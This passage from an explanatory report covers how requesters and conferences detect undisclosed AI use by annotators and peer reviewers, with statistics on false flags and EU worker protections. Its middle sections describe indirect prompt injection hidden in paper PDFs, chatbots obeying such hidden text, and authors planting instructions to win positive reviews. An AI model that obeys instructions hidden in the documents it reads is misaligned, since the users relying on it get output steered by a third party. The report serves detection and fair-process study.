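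A supervisor without this experience may rely on a list of suspicious words or punctuation marks. People who check OpenAI contractors' work may do the same because they cannot use detectors. Such lists go out of date because developers keep changing their models. Desai and colleagues describe some current differences. For example, Claude tends to put spaces around dashes, and GPT tends to leave out the comma before "and" in a list. They also found that style can change quickly between versions. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5 to its developer, Moonshot, but mistook nearly all texts by the later Kimi K3 for Claude's.

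Workers can delete well-known signs of AI writing, and honest people can adopt them from what they read. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote 31% of the text on better-quality web pages in August 2026. Anyone who reads that much AI prose may start to use words like "meticulous" in their own writing.

Both kinds of change can distort a corpus estimate. In the earlier example, an adjective appeared in 0.44% of sentences, and the estimated AI share was 10%. If people now use the adjective in 0.3% of their own sentences instead of 0.1%, the true share is 4%. If people haven't changed but newer chatbots use it in 1% of sentences instead of 3.5%, the true share is 38%. A requester can update Q by generating new AI text, but updating P requires recent text that people wrote under supervision.

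### Short reasons from annotators

Annotators who compare chatbot replies may write only one to three sentences about each choice, and detectors are less accurate on short texts. Suppose a detector's scores for single AI and human sentences follow two bell curves whose averages are one standard deviation apart. If it averages the scores of independent sentences and flags 1% of human texts, it will catch 9% of AI texts with one sentence, 28% with three, 75% with nine and over 99% with 25.

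A requester can get more text by combining a worker's reasons. Thirty reasons of 30 words each come to 900 words, more than the 751-word average in Desai and colleagues' tests. But one person's sentences are not independent, so someone whose natural style resembles a chatbot's will look more suspicious as the text gets longer. A detector trained on continuous prose may also misread a list of unrelated remarks. The requester should first try the method on combined reasons that workers wrote under supervision, and compare a suspect's reasons with that person's supervised writing.

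The combined text may also help in choosing a reference model for the answer-similarity and peer-prediction checks. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of stories, news articles and opinion pieces by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though it almost never identified a recent model exactly. No one appears to have tested this on the short reasons annotators give for their answers.

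Polished grammar, unlike a phrase that the requester planted for a model to repeat, doesn't show that a worker handed the task to AI. An annotator who writes "Reply A wrong, the medicine dose is too high" and has a chatbot tidy the sentence has still made the judgement. The content of a reason is more useful than its grammar. A reason that mentions a specific error in one reply shows that someone or something examined it, while "Reply A is clearer and more comprehensive" could accompany almost any choice. Honest people in a hurry also write vague reasons, so vagueness is grounds for rejecting the work under a quality rule that applies to everyone, whether or not they used AI.

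### ICLR's response

ICLR took a similar approach when complaints about AI-written reviews spread in November 2025. With 76,139 reviews by 18,054 people (ICLR, 2026), its organisers could not investigate every text closely. They announced that they would use detectors only to decide which papers and reviews to examine first. The senior researchers who oversee the reviewing would then look for problems that a person could verify.

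In papers, the problems were extensive undisclosed AI use and false claims or invented references. Reviewers were also responsible for whatever they posted, and those who submitted very poor reviews with false claims or invented references could have their own papers rejected. Authors who received such a review could send the evidence to the organisers in confidence.

An invented reference is a violation whoever wrote it, so the organisers did not have to prove that a model wrote it. But checking for invented references misses undisclosed AI reviews that are accurate and competent.

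ICLR's 2027 rules are meant to preserve evidence of the reviewer's own judgement. Reviewers who use AI to polish a review must also submit the original, which the paper's authors do not see. ICLR treats a substantial mismatch between the two versions, or any use of AI to write the original, as misrepresentation, and may reject all of the reviewer's own papers. Organisers can check whether the criticisms were in the original, but they can't be sure that the reviewer thought of them, because someone can read a chatbot's criticisms and type them out as rough notes.

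## Placing hidden instructions that only a model would follow

A conference can hide an instruction in a paper's PDF before sending it to reviewers. People don't see the instruction on the page, but a chatbot given the file receives it with the rest of the text. The instruction is to use a certain phrase in the review, so if that phrase appears in the submitted review, a model has probably read the file. Security researchers call this technique indirect prompt injection and usually treat it as an attack, because it lets whoever prepared a document steer a chatbot that someone else is using.

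### Why the phrase has to be random

In *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) draw a sign at random for each paper from a long list. Honest reviewers never see the draw, so it can't affect what they write. This avoids two problems with planting a phrase because it was rare in past reviews. A reviewer who happens to like that phrase would match it every time, and habits change as people pick up wording from chatbots.

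Suppose an honest review contains v of the W signs on the list. The chance that the sign drawn for that paper is one of them is v/W, however unusual the reviewer's style. For a whole conference with n reviews,

chance of at least one false flag ≤ (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / W

The organisers can count the v's in the reviews they receive, so they don't need to assume anything about how people write.

Rao and colleagues tried three kinds of sign. The first was an invented citation that combined one of 9,999 common surnames with one of 11 years. The second was a five-part opening phrase, such as "This paper explores the key aspect", and the third was a technical term that few papers had listed as a keyword. They counted these signs in 10,022 ICLR reviews from 2021, before ChatGPT was released. They then added 100 AI-written reviews containing planted signs and tested how many of these they could catch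 while keeping the chance of falsely flagging even one review below 1%.

| Sign | Length of list | Average number in a 2021 review | Expected false flags with no correction | AI reviews caught at the 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | 109,989 | 0.032 | 0.003 | 100% |
| Opening phrase | 1,200 | 0.012 | 0.1 | 6% |
| Technical term | 1,000 | 4.6 | 46 | 0% |

The technical terms were rare as keywords but common in reviews, so simply flagging every match would have implicated about 46 honest reviewers.

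The usual correction for many tests fails here. For a single review, Rao and colleagues flag a match only if the review contains at most αW signs from the list, where α is the acceptable false positive rate. The Bonferroni correction divides that limit by the number of reviews. With the citations and α = 0.05, the limit becomes 0.05 × 109,989 / 10,022, or 0.55. Every review with a planted sign contains at least one, so the test could never flag anything. Their alternative shares the limit across the whole collection:

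1. Count how often every sign on the list appears in every review, without looking up which sign went with which paper.
2. If the total is at most αW, keep all the reviews.
3. Otherwise, set aside reviews that contain many signs, and signs that occur in many reviews, until the total is low enough.
4. Look up the draws and flag each remaining review that contains its own paper's sign.

The 2021 reviews contained about 320 citations from the list and the AI reviews added about 100, well below the limit of 1,100 for α = 0.01, so nothing had to be set aside. At a stricter α of 0.001, the test still caught 92 of the 100 AI reviews. It raised no false flags at either α, in the 2021 reviews or in 28,028 reviews from 2024.

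These detection rates apply only to reviews in which a model has left the sign, and models don't always follow the instruction. With the simplest way of hiding the text, the citation appeared in 95% to 100% of reviews by four older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Torrielli's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Peer Review* reports that ChatGPT followed hidden instructions 78% of the time and Gemini 86%. Those instructions were more intrusive, such as telling the model to praise a paper regardless of quality.

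### Two policies at ICML 2026

ICML used a version of this method in 2026 to enforce Policy A, its ban on language models. Policy B let reviewers use a model to help them understand a paper and polish a review. But they could give the paper only to a model that did not train on it, and they could not ask for a summary or for questions to put to the authors.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 7,041 of the 23,918 main-track papers (29%) required Policy A, and the rest allowed either. Of the 16,824 reviewers the organisers asked, 2,726 preferred A, 5,711 preferred B and 8,387 would accept either. Anyone whose own paper required A had to be willing to review under A. Policy A ultimately applied to 63% of reviewers, including most of those who would accept either. Agarwal and colleagues stress that nobody who strongly preferred B had to follow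 A. However, area chairs, who oversee groups of papers, later invited another 486 reviewers, who had to follow A without being asked for a preference.

The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper, so the chance of drawing any given pair was less than one in ten billion. Shortly before the submission deadline, they tested leading models, most of which followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time. A program then searched the reviews for both phrases, and a person checked every match in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only mentioning it. The organisers did not use general AI-text detectors.

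The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one of the roughly 53,000 Policy A reviews at 0.0001. This is much higher than 53,000 divided by 14.5 billion, because an honest review can contain several dictionary phrases and therefore many pairs. If they calculated the figure as Rao and colleagues did, it corresponds to about 27 pairs per review, roughly the number that eight phrases would form.

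The check flagged 795 reviews by 506 people, and the organisers deleted those reviews. They also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool, along with all their reviews, because more than half of each person's reviews had been flagged. Authors had to nominate a "reciprocal reviewer" for each paper, usually one of themselves, and 398 of the 506 held that role for one or more papers. The organisers rejected those papers, 497 in total or about 2% of submissions. The other 108 people were not reciprocal reviewers, so their violations did not lead to any rejections.

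The small error rate covers only accidental matches. A match doesn't show what the reviewer asked the model to do, because a chatbot can include the phrases whether the reviewer wanted an entire critique or help with the wording. Either use violated Policy A. The same check flagged 2.9% of about 34,000 reviews under Policy B, but the organisers took no action because those reviewers were allowed to give the paper to a model.

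### Why 795 is a minimum

The 795 reviews are 1.5% of those written under Policy A. With almost no false positives, the correction for a flagged rate reduces to

true rate = 1.5% / sensitivity

If the check caught 80% of the reviews that involved AI, the true rate would be 1.9%. The rate would be 15% if it caught 10%, and 30% if it caught 5%. Nobody knows which is closest. In the organisers' tests, 80% of model outputs contained the phrases, but the check may have caught a smaller share of actual AI use, because it only worked if the reviewer gave the marked file to a model and left both phrases in the review.

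Reviewers can edit the phrases out of the text, and those who have heard about the method have a reason to look for them. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the method was publicly known for almost the whole review period, is not difficult to circumvent and may catch only the most careless violations.

After the conference, Kim and colleagues surveyed reviewers anonymously. Of the 732 respondents who said they had worked under Policy A, 165 (22.5%) admitted using a language model. The survey excluded reviewers the check had caught, but they made up only about 5% of those under Policy A. Respondents were more likely than other reviewers to have won a reviewing award, but adjusting for this barely changed the result. The true rate among all reviewers may still be higher or lower, because only a small fraction answered and some respondents may not have admitted breaking the rule.

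Results from Pangram's detector are consistent with this. Among reviewers whom the organisers had assigned to a policy at random, it classified 48% of Policy A reviews and 35% of Policy B reviews as human-written, and the rest as AI-generated or mixed. The other 52% of Policy A reviews are not all violations, because the detector often flags light corrections and Policy A allowed spelling and grammar checkers. Since the assignment was random, the difference between the two groups shows that the ban reduced AI use, even though many people ignored it.

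Dividing 1.5% by the survey's figure or the detector's would not give the sensitivity of the hidden-phrase check, because each measures something different from the check. The survey counts people who used a model at least once, even for a single sentence, while the check counts reviews. A requester could measure sensitivity by asking volunteers to write reviews with a model in their usual way and counting how many reviews contain the planted phrases. The result would hold only until models or people's habits changed. Some survey respondents praised the method but called it "already obsolete", because both reviewers and newer models could get around it.

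### The dispute over hidden instructions

The objection that the method is deceptive became prominent in 2026, when NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, also hid instructions in papers. NeurIPS (2026) forbids reviewers from sharing submissions with "unsanctioned LLMs". The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sören Auer, who called the method "a trap that presumes bad faith" and argued that it damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Sara Atito, an AI researcher, objected that the method puts too much blame on reviewers and does not address the larger problems of peer review.

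Nihar Shah, who helped to develop the method and was ICML's scientific integrity chair, told The Transmitter that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" for it. The method can also be defended on the grounds that ICML's reviewers had accepted a clear rule, saw their assigned policy on every paper, and knew that a violation could lead to the rejection of their own work. This answers the complaint that they did not know what was forbidden. It answers the complaint about deception less well, because the policy warned of penalties but did not mention hidden text, so reviewers who accepted the ban had not agreed to a covert test. A conference could meet much of this objection by telling reviewers that papers may contain hidden checks, without disclosing the phrases, though the warning would also make some people look for them.

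According to The Transmitter, NeurIPS's phrases include "This work addresses the central challenge" and "The claims of the paper", either of which a person might write. That is acceptable if each paper has its own random combination from a long list, but Atito found the same instruction in all four papers she was reviewing. If the phrases were also the same, Rao and colleagues' guarantee would not apply, and someone who naturally writes that way could match on every paper. Outsiders can't work out the method's false positive rate because NeurIPS declined to discuss the details, saying that doing so would make the method less effective.

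A screen reader may read a hidden instruction aloud, because it generally works from the text in the file rather than its appearance. A blind reviewer might take the instruction for a genuine request from the conference and include the phrases it asks for. The review would then look like one from a chatbot, and checking it by hand would not reveal the mistake. There appears to be no documented case of this, but Auer found something similar when he converted PDFs into Word documents and some of the instructions became visible. Organisers can reduce the risk by testing marked files with screen readers, offering unmarked copies, and asking flagged reviewers how they read the paper.

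Reviewers who find a hidden instruction may also blame the paper's authors. Auer rejected one paper for this reason, and withdrew his complaint only after he found instructions in a second paper and read about them online. His suspicion was reasonable, because some authors do hide instructions to win favourable reviews. Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026) reports that Taylor & Francis retracted a study containing phrases such as "immediately write a positive review". NeurIPS said it told reviewers who noticed its instructions not to penalise the papers, but this does not help authors whose reviewers never ask about them. Telling all reviewers beforehand would protect authors better.

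The penalty at ICML also affected people who had done nothing wrong, because when the organisers rejected a paper over its reciprocal reviewer, every co-author lost the submission too. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues had warned in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that a reviewer who failed in their duties might have all their papers rejected, and ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* adds that this could happen regardless of the papers' merit. Co-authors could therefore know the risk when they submitted, but they could do little to reduce it, because reviews are confidential and they could not supervise how a colleague wrote one. The organisers applied a narrower penalty than the rules allowed, rejecting only papers for which the person was the designated reviewer.

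Defenders of the penalty can reply that without it, a reviewer risks little by pasting in a chatbot's text. Critics can cite Kim and colleagues' experiment, in which papers that the organisers randomly moved to Policy A fared almost the same as papers that stayed under Policy B. The average score was 3.31 out of 6 under A and 3.32 under B, and the acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%. But the experiment compared two policies that many people broke, so it can't establish that a review copied from a chatbot is harmless to the paper that receives it.

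### Using the method in annotation

The random draw works equally well outside peer review. Rao and colleagues tried it on 52 research grant proposals, and GPT-4o included the invented citation in 89% of its reviews. Annotation tasks that ask for written reasons are harder, because a worker is more likely to notice and delete an odd phrase in 30 words than in a review of 3,500 characters. A worker who gives a model only part of the task may also leave out the hidden instruction. Browser agents read the page themselves, which may be why hidden instructions were among the five tests that worked in Zhang, Walatka and colleagues' study of online surveys.

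For preference labels, the grade a worker chooses could itself be the sign of AI use. Suppose a requester adds 20 comparisons, each with a hidden instruction to choose a particular grade, drawn at random from six. An honest worker has a one-in-six chance of matching each hidden grade, regardless of how they judge the replies. They should match about three times, and their chance of matching 12 or more times is 0.000015. With 12 matches as the threshold, a requester could test 500 workers and keep the chance of any false flag below 1%. A worker who copies every answer from a chatbot that follows the instructions 80% of the time would reach the threshold with 99% probability.

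This design avoids the main weakness of the answer-similarity tests, since the requester doesn't need to know how often honest people agree with a model. No published study appears to have tried it on preference labels. Torrielli's results suggest that a hidden instruction can change a chatbot's verdict as well as its wording, but a worker who glances at the replies may notice that the chatbot's choice makes no sense. The requester would have to measure how often current models comply, and do so again with each new release.

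Annotation also gives workers more chances to discover the check. A conference runs one round of reviewing, whereas contractors may do similar tasks for months and tell each other what they notice. If a requester allows AI for translation or explanation, a match would not distinguish permitted help from a copied judgement, which was also ICML's problem under Policy B. The requester must also keep the extra comparisons out of the training data, because workers who use AI will have given them arbitrary grades, and a chatbot trained on the marked text could learn to follow instructions hidden in documents.

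## Deciding whether the evidence justifies action against a worker

An honest reviewer will almost never write a phrase that the organisers drew at random from a long enough list. Most other checks flag honest workers more often. Before withholding pay or dismissing someone, a requester needs to know how likely a flag is to be right, which depends on both the check and the contamination rate.

### What a flag means at different contamination rates

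Suppose a check has a sensitivity of 70% and a false positive rate of 2%, and a requester runs it on 1,000 workers.

| Contamination rate | AI users flagged | Honest workers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 210 | 14 | 94% |
| 10% | 70 | 18 | 80% |
| 1% | 7 | 20 | 26% |

The check has the same error rates in all three cases. But at a contamination rate of 1%, only ten of the 1,000 workers used AI without disclosing it, so the check correctly flags about 7 workers and wrongly flags about 20 honest ones.

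The same calculation is easier to extend to several checks in terms of odds:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × (s / f)

Here s is the sensitivity and f is the false positive rate. Their ratio, 35 in this example, is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often the check flags AI users than honest workers. At a contamination rate of 10%, the odds that a worker used AI are 1 to 9 before the flag and 35 to 9 after it, which is a probability of about 80%.

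If the requester wants 95% of flags to be right, the false positive rate can be at most 0.4% when 10% of workers use AI, and 0.04% when 1% do. Rates that low are hard to verify, because a check that flags none of n honest workers could still have a false positive rate as high as about 3/n. The requester would need to test about 730 supervised workers without a single false flag to establish a rate of 0.4%, and about 8,000 to establish 0.04%.

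The contamination rate is also uncertain. For the same survey, Xu and Malkin estimated it at 8% on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. With the check above, a flag would be right 75% of the time at the lower rate and over 99% of the time at the higher one, even if the two flagged workers had behaved identically. Even without a check, a requester could be fairly sure at 84% that any given worker used AI, but that would hardly justify dismissing everyone. When the consequence is serious, it is fairer to assume a low contamination rate, so that the case rests on the worker's own behavior rather than other people's.

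### Combining several checks

If two checks make their errors independently, the requester can multiply their likelihood ratios. A timing check that flags 50% of AI users and 10% of honest workers has a ratio of 5. An answer-similarity test that flags 60% of AI users and 3% of honest workers has a ratio of 20. If 10% of workers use AI and both checks flag the same worker, the odds that this worker used AI are 1/9 × 5 × 20, or about 11 to 1, a probability of 92%. If only 1% of workers use AI, the probability is 50%.

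Checks that don't flag a worker are also evidence. Their likelihood ratio is (1 − s)/(1 − f). For the check in the table, this is 0.30/0.98, or about 0.31. If a requester runs two independent checks like this one and only one flags a worker, the combined ratio is about 11. At a contamination rate of 10%, the probability that this worker used AI is 54%, compared with 80% if the requester counts only the flag.

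Multiplying likelihood ratios is wrong when checks tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two text detectors each flag 70% of AI users and 2% of honest workers, which gives each a ratio of 35. Multiplying the ratios gives 1,225, so if 1% of workers use AI, a double flag would seem to be right 93% of the time. But both detectors may react to polished prose. If the second flags half of the honest workers flagged by the first, 1% of honest workers get a double flag, instead of the 0.04% expected if the detectors' errors were independent. If 60% of AI users also get a double flag, the true ratio is 0.60/0.01 = 60, and a double flag is right only 38% of the time.

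The requester can measure this overlap by counting the supervised workers whom both checks flag. In the example, there would be about three among 300 honest workers, but usually none if the checks were independent. Other pairs of checks may overlap too. Omega and the conditioned peer-prediction score both depend on how closely a worker's answers follow a model's. Someone who drafts in another language and pastes in a translation may trigger both a paste log and a text detector for the same innocent reason. A requester who can't measure the overlap should count only the strongest check of each kind.

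### The Brown University exam

Evidence of AI use can also be strong for a group but weak for each person in it, as in one Brown University economics class. The professor, Roberto Serrano, gave 86 students eleven hours to complete a two-hour take-home midterm and put them on their honour not to consult anything. They averaged 96 out of 100, while his earlier midterms, which he considered easier, had averaged between 65 and 80. Serrano then announced a supervised final and said he would void the midterm unless the two sets of grades roughly matched. Twenty-seven students dropped the course or skipped the final. The 59 who took it averaged 48.8, compared with 95.7 on the midterm. Serrano publicly concluded that at least 50 students had used AI.

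A fall of 47 points has several possible explanations that don't involve cheating. Students at home have more time and less anxiety, the final may have been harder, and people who were lucky the first time tend to do worse the second. Topaz and Bahl point out that these explanations, as usually stated, lower everyone's score by a similar amount, so the students who did best on the midterm should still tend to do best on the final. The correlation between the two exams should then be roughly 0.4 to 0.7, but it was 0.06. Individual changes also ranged from a gain of 4 points to a loss of 100.

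To test whether the midterm scores were related to the final scores, they ran a permutation test, shuffling the final scores among the students 100,000 times and calculating the correlation each time. In 95% of the shuffles, the correlation was between −0.25 and 0.26, so the observed 0.06 is well within the range expected if the scores were unrelated (p = 0.65). A version that used students' ranks gave p = 0.36, and another that can detect any kind of relationship gave p = 0.62.

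A high p-value does not prove that the scores were unrelated, because 59 students may be too few to reveal a weak link. Topaz and Bahl therefore ran the test on simulated classes with links of known strength. The test detected the link 93% of the time when the average correlation in the recorded scores was about 0.41, but only 23% of the time when it was about 0.16. The result is good evidence against a strong link but does not rule out a weak one.

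They also simulated classes in which nobody cheated, adjusting each simulation to reproduce both class averages. A simulated class counted as a match if its correlation was no higher than the real class's and its score changes varied at least as much.

| What changed between the exams | Simulated classes that matched |
|---|---|
| Everyone's expected score fell by the same amount | 0 of 2,000 |
| Students' command of the subject changed by very different amounts | 2 of 300 |
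| The final tested partly different abilities (correlation of 0.5) | 2 of 300 |
| The final tested mostly different abilities (correlation of 0.25) | 30 of 300 |
| The final tested entirely unrelated abilities | 124 of 300 |

A uniform fall could produce the pattern only if the exams were so unreliable that most of the variation in scores was chance. A final that tested unrelated abilities could easily produce it without cheating. One professor wrote both exams for the same course, and Topaz and Bahl know of no public account that the final covered different material, so that explanation looks less likely than AI use. But this judgement is based on the circumstances, not the scores. Copying from other students would also produce the same scores as copying from a chatbot.

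The scores don't support Serrano's count of 50 either. Topaz and Bahl fitted a model that mixes two kinds of student, those whose two scores are linked and those whose scores are not. The best fit gave the second kind a weight of 96.5%. That weight can't be taken as the share of students who cheated, because when they fitted the same model to simulated classes without any AI use, the average weight ranged from 16% to 85%, depending on how they had generated the scores.

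The scores also can't establish that a particular student cheated. An honest student can have a bad day, and a student who used AI on the midterm can still do well on the final. Three students got zero on the final, but they might just have given up. About 22 of the 27 students who dropped the course had perfect midterms, but an honest student might also drop a course after learning that one supervised exam could decide most of the grade. Topaz and Bahl refused to publish a probability for each student because a ranked list would look like evidence about individuals.

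The midterm papers gave Serrano better evidence about individuals than the scores did, because many contained the same convoluted proof that ChatGPT produced. Students could have copied the proof from each other, but he could have asked each of them to explain it. He voided the midterm for everyone and based 80% of the course grade on the final, which the scores justified better than they justified his accusation. A requester with similar evidence about a batch of labels can discard the batch, pay everyone who worked on it and collect the labels again.

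### From a flag to a decision

A requester who wants to act against an individual can reduce mistakes by following these steps:

1. Before looking at any results, write down which checks to run, the threshold for each and what will happen after a flag.
2. Measure the error rates on supervised workers doing the same tasks and on answers from several current models, including answers that someone has edited.
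3. Run the checks on everyone, with a threshold that allows for the number of workers.
4. Look for confirmation in a different kind of evidence, preferably from new work.
5. Show the worker the evidence, ask for an explanation, and offer a supervised retest or an interview.
6. Give the decision to someone who has the authority to disregard the flag, and any appeal to someone else.
7. Record the outcomes. If appeals clear 10 of 50 flagged workers, at least a fifth of the flags were probably wrong.

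The first step stops a requester from choosing whichever threshold catches a person already under suspicion. For the second step, Hao and Fauss say that a detector whose results can have serious consequences must have known error rates, measured against a specified comparison group, and must still work after a reasonable amount of editing. When they built a detector for essays, they sampled 2,000 human essays on two questions from a high-stakes writing test and had ChatGPT write 200 on each question, with deliberate typing and grammar errors. The detector had difficulty separating the two groups when they tested it on extracts shorter than about 100 words.

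For the fourth step, a second text detector adds little independent evidence. If a worker's preference labels match a model's too closely, a log of copied text or new comparisons with hidden instructions would be better confirmation. A supervisor who rereads the work knowing it was flagged isn't independent either, because they will be looking for signs of AI use. The requester can mix flagged and unflagged work and ask the supervisor to judge all of it without knowing which is which.

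### Supervised retests and interviews

In a retest, the worker does similar tasks under observation, but honest people's results also change when they are observed. Topaz and Bahl cite an analysis of 49 studies in which people scored 0.2 standard deviations higher on average without supervision. In the few studies that tested the same people both ways, the correlation between the two scores was 0.58. If scores follow a bell curve and honest workers are no more consistent than that, someone who scores two standard deviations above average unsupervised should score only 1.2 above average under supervision, and about 8% of such workers would drop to average or below. Some people in those studies may have cheated, so honest workers are probably more consistent, but one disappointing retest is still weak evidence.

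The requester should therefore also give the retest to some unsuspected workers. Suppose their accuracy falls by 5 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A 10-point fall in a suspect's accuracy would then be unremarkable. A 30-point fall would be 2.5 standard deviations larger than average, and about 0.6% of honest workers would have a fall at least that large if the changes follow a bell curve.

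Preference labels need a different test, because people often change their minds and a worker who contradicts earlier labels has done nothing suspicious. The requester can give the worker new comparisons under supervision and see whether they still agree with the chatbot. Suppose a worker matched the chatbot on 36 of 40 comparisons originally and matches it on 35 of 40 in the retest. Their taste resembles the chatbot's, and the requester can clear them. If they match it on only 22, similar taste can't explain the original result. A score of about 30 is mostly inconclusive, because an honest worker with a true agreement rate of 75% could have reached the first score by luck.

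An interview is cheaper and suits written work better. The interviewer can show the worker a few recent tasks and ask them to point to the error they cited, or to say what would have changed their choice. The interview should take place soon after the work, since few people remember one comparison out of several hundred. A worker who used a chatbot may pass by repeating its explanation if they read it before submitting, while an honest worker may do badly because they are nervous or struggle to explain a choice in a second language. Giving the same interview to some workers who are not under suspicion provides the requester with a fair standard of comparison.

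Workers should be paid for this time and be able to use their normal assistive software. They should also be able to choose between the two methods, because some people have good reasons to refuse a webcam or screen recording.

### Matching the proof to the consequence

How sure a requester needs to be depends on the harm that each kind of mistake does. Let h be the harm of acting against an honest worker and m the harm of taking no action against an AI user. Acting does less expected harm than waiting when the probability that the worker used AI is greater than

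h / (h + m)

If a wrongful dismissal is 99 times as harmful as leaving an AI user in place, the requester should be at least 99% sure that the worker used AI before dismissing them. The example harms in the table below show how quickly the requirements rise. The last two columns give the combined likelihood ratio that the evidence must reach.

| Action | Assumed h : m | Probability needed | Ratio needed if 10% use AI | Ratio needed if 1% use AI |
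|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review more of the worker's answers | 1 : 4 | 20% | 2.25 | 25 |
| Exclude the data but pay for it | 1 : 1 | 50% | 9 | 99 |
| Withhold pay | 9 : 1 | 90% | 81 | 891 |
| Dismiss the worker | 99 : 1 | 99% | 891 | 9,801 |

The check at the start of this section, with a likelihood ratio of 35, justifies extra review at either contamination rate. It justifies excluding the data only at the higher rate, and it never justifies withholding pay. If the requester dismissed all 88 workers flagged at a 10% contamination rate, 18 honest people would lose their jobs.

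Many cases are easier to decide when the requester treats excluding data and withholding pay as separate decisions. A requester with moderate suspicions can leave the answers out and still pay for them. Excluding answers can skew the data if the check flags people with unusual opinions more often, but it doesn't take anyone's wages.

The harm may also fall on people who weren't under suspicion, such as the co-authors of the papers that ICML rejected.

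### Who bears the errors

Losing a few days' pay would be serious for many annotators. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 interviews, conducted by the union and the advocacy group TechEquity. Median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year, so a mistaken suspension would cost someone on that pay $435 a week. In the survey, 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities, and a quarter relied on public assistance. These percentages may not hold for the whole workforce, because the sample is small and the organisations that ran the survey campaign for these workers.

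The same working conditions can produce false flags. More than half of the respondents who had an estimated time per task felt it was often too short for accurate work, and 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. A timing check may flag a worker who rushes to meet a time limit, and someone without training may get easy items wrong and hard ones right.

An average false positive rate can also hide large differences between groups. Suppose a check flags 1% of 800 honest workers who are fluent in English and 6% of 200 who are not. The overall rate is 2%, but 12 of the 20 false flags fall on a fifth of the workforce. Text detectors had this problem in 2023, and even good ones still flag grammar corrections. Topaz and Bahl give a similar warning, based on a survey of 14,086 Australian students in which those who spoke another language at home were more likely to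 report paying someone to do their work. A procedure that acts on group patterns can treat people's language as misconduct.

An accusation harms even people who are eventually cleared. In a study that Topaz and Bahl cite, students who went through cheating proceedings described the experience as "mess, stress and trauma". Failing to detect undisclosed AI use mainly harms the requester, who pays for and trains on a model's answers, and honest colleagues, whose work loses value.

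### Testing standards and European law

Testing organisations have long had rules for such cases. Under the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish, an organisation that may cancel a score over suspected misconduct should explain the type of evidence and the procedure to the candidate and give them a timely chance to respond. These professional guidelines are for tests and don't bind annotation firms, and they set no numerical threshold for guilt. Hao and Fauss think the most challenging question of all is what evidence justifies an accusation, and that the people affected in each setting have to agree on an answer.

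European Union law is more specific. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers companies that organise paid work electronically and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. It applies to online work as well as deliveries, wherever the company is based, as long as the person works in the EU. People who work through an intermediary must get the same protection. The directive would probably cover an annotation firm or survey platform that runs the checks described here on contractors in the EU. It covers only paid work, so it would not apply to a conference with volunteer reviewers.

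Its rules apply even if a person makes the final decision, because it counts a system that merely supports decisions as an automated decision-making system. A detector whose flags go to a supervisor is therefore included. The main duties are:

- **Notice.** The company must tell workers, by their first working day, what it monitors and why. It must also disclose the main factors behind automated decisions, their relative importance, and the grounds for suspending an account or refusing payment.
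- **A human decision.** A person must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account. The people who oversee the systems need the training and authority to overrule them, and the company may not punish them for doing so.
- **Reasons.** The worker must get written reasons for a suspension, termination or refusal of payment no later than the day it takes effect.
- **Review.** If the worker asks for a review, the company must answer in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the company must correct it within two weeks of making it, or pay compensation where correction is impossible.

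These duties conflict with some current practice. Cox reported that OpenAI instructed people who check contractors' work not to share their reasons for suspicion. A company covered by the directive could not dismiss someone over a detector's flag without giving reasons. It would probably also have to disclose that it uses hidden instructions, although the directive does not expressly require it to reveal the exact phrases or thresholds.

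The directive also restricts the evidence that automated systems may gather. They may not collect data while someone is neither working nor looking for work, process private conversations, or infer a disability or state of health. A platform therefore can't scan workers' private chats for tips on evading its checks, or use typing patterns to guess that someone has a motor impairment. It also may not identify people by comparing their biometric data with a database of other people's, which would rule out searching typing records to find out who is behind an account. Comparing a worker's typing with their own earlier record may be treated differently.

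Courts can order a company to disclose its evidence, even if it is confidential, and workers must have access to impartial dispute resolution. Data protection authorities can fine companies up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater, which is the higher limit in the General Data Protection Regulation. The rules on reasons and review do not apply to people who count as "business users" under another EU regulation, and they do not change national dismissal procedures.

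EU countries had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reports that only four did. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, names them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia have implemented parts of the directive. Where national law doesn't yet implement the directive, a contractor generally can't enforce it against a private company. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, warn that people who work through apps can still lose their income overnight when a company deactivates their account. The General Data Protection Regulation already gives people in every member state some protection against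 significant decisions made entirely by software.

The directive sets no standard for how accurate a check must be or how sure a company must be before it dismisses someone. A supervisor who approves every flag without looking at the work might satisfy the rule that a human must decide, but would add no evidence. A company could then dismiss an honest worker, and promptly give written reasons, on the basis of a flag with a 26% chance of being right.

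## Preventing AI use and correcting the data it has affected

A requester who discourages AI use beforehand has fewer difficult decisions to make about individual workers later. The fullest evidence on how to do this comes from two experiments that Veselovsky and colleagues ran on Prolific in July 2023 to follow up their Mechanical Turk study. They report both experiments in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, a 2025 article in *Communications of the ACM*.

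### Requests and obstacles

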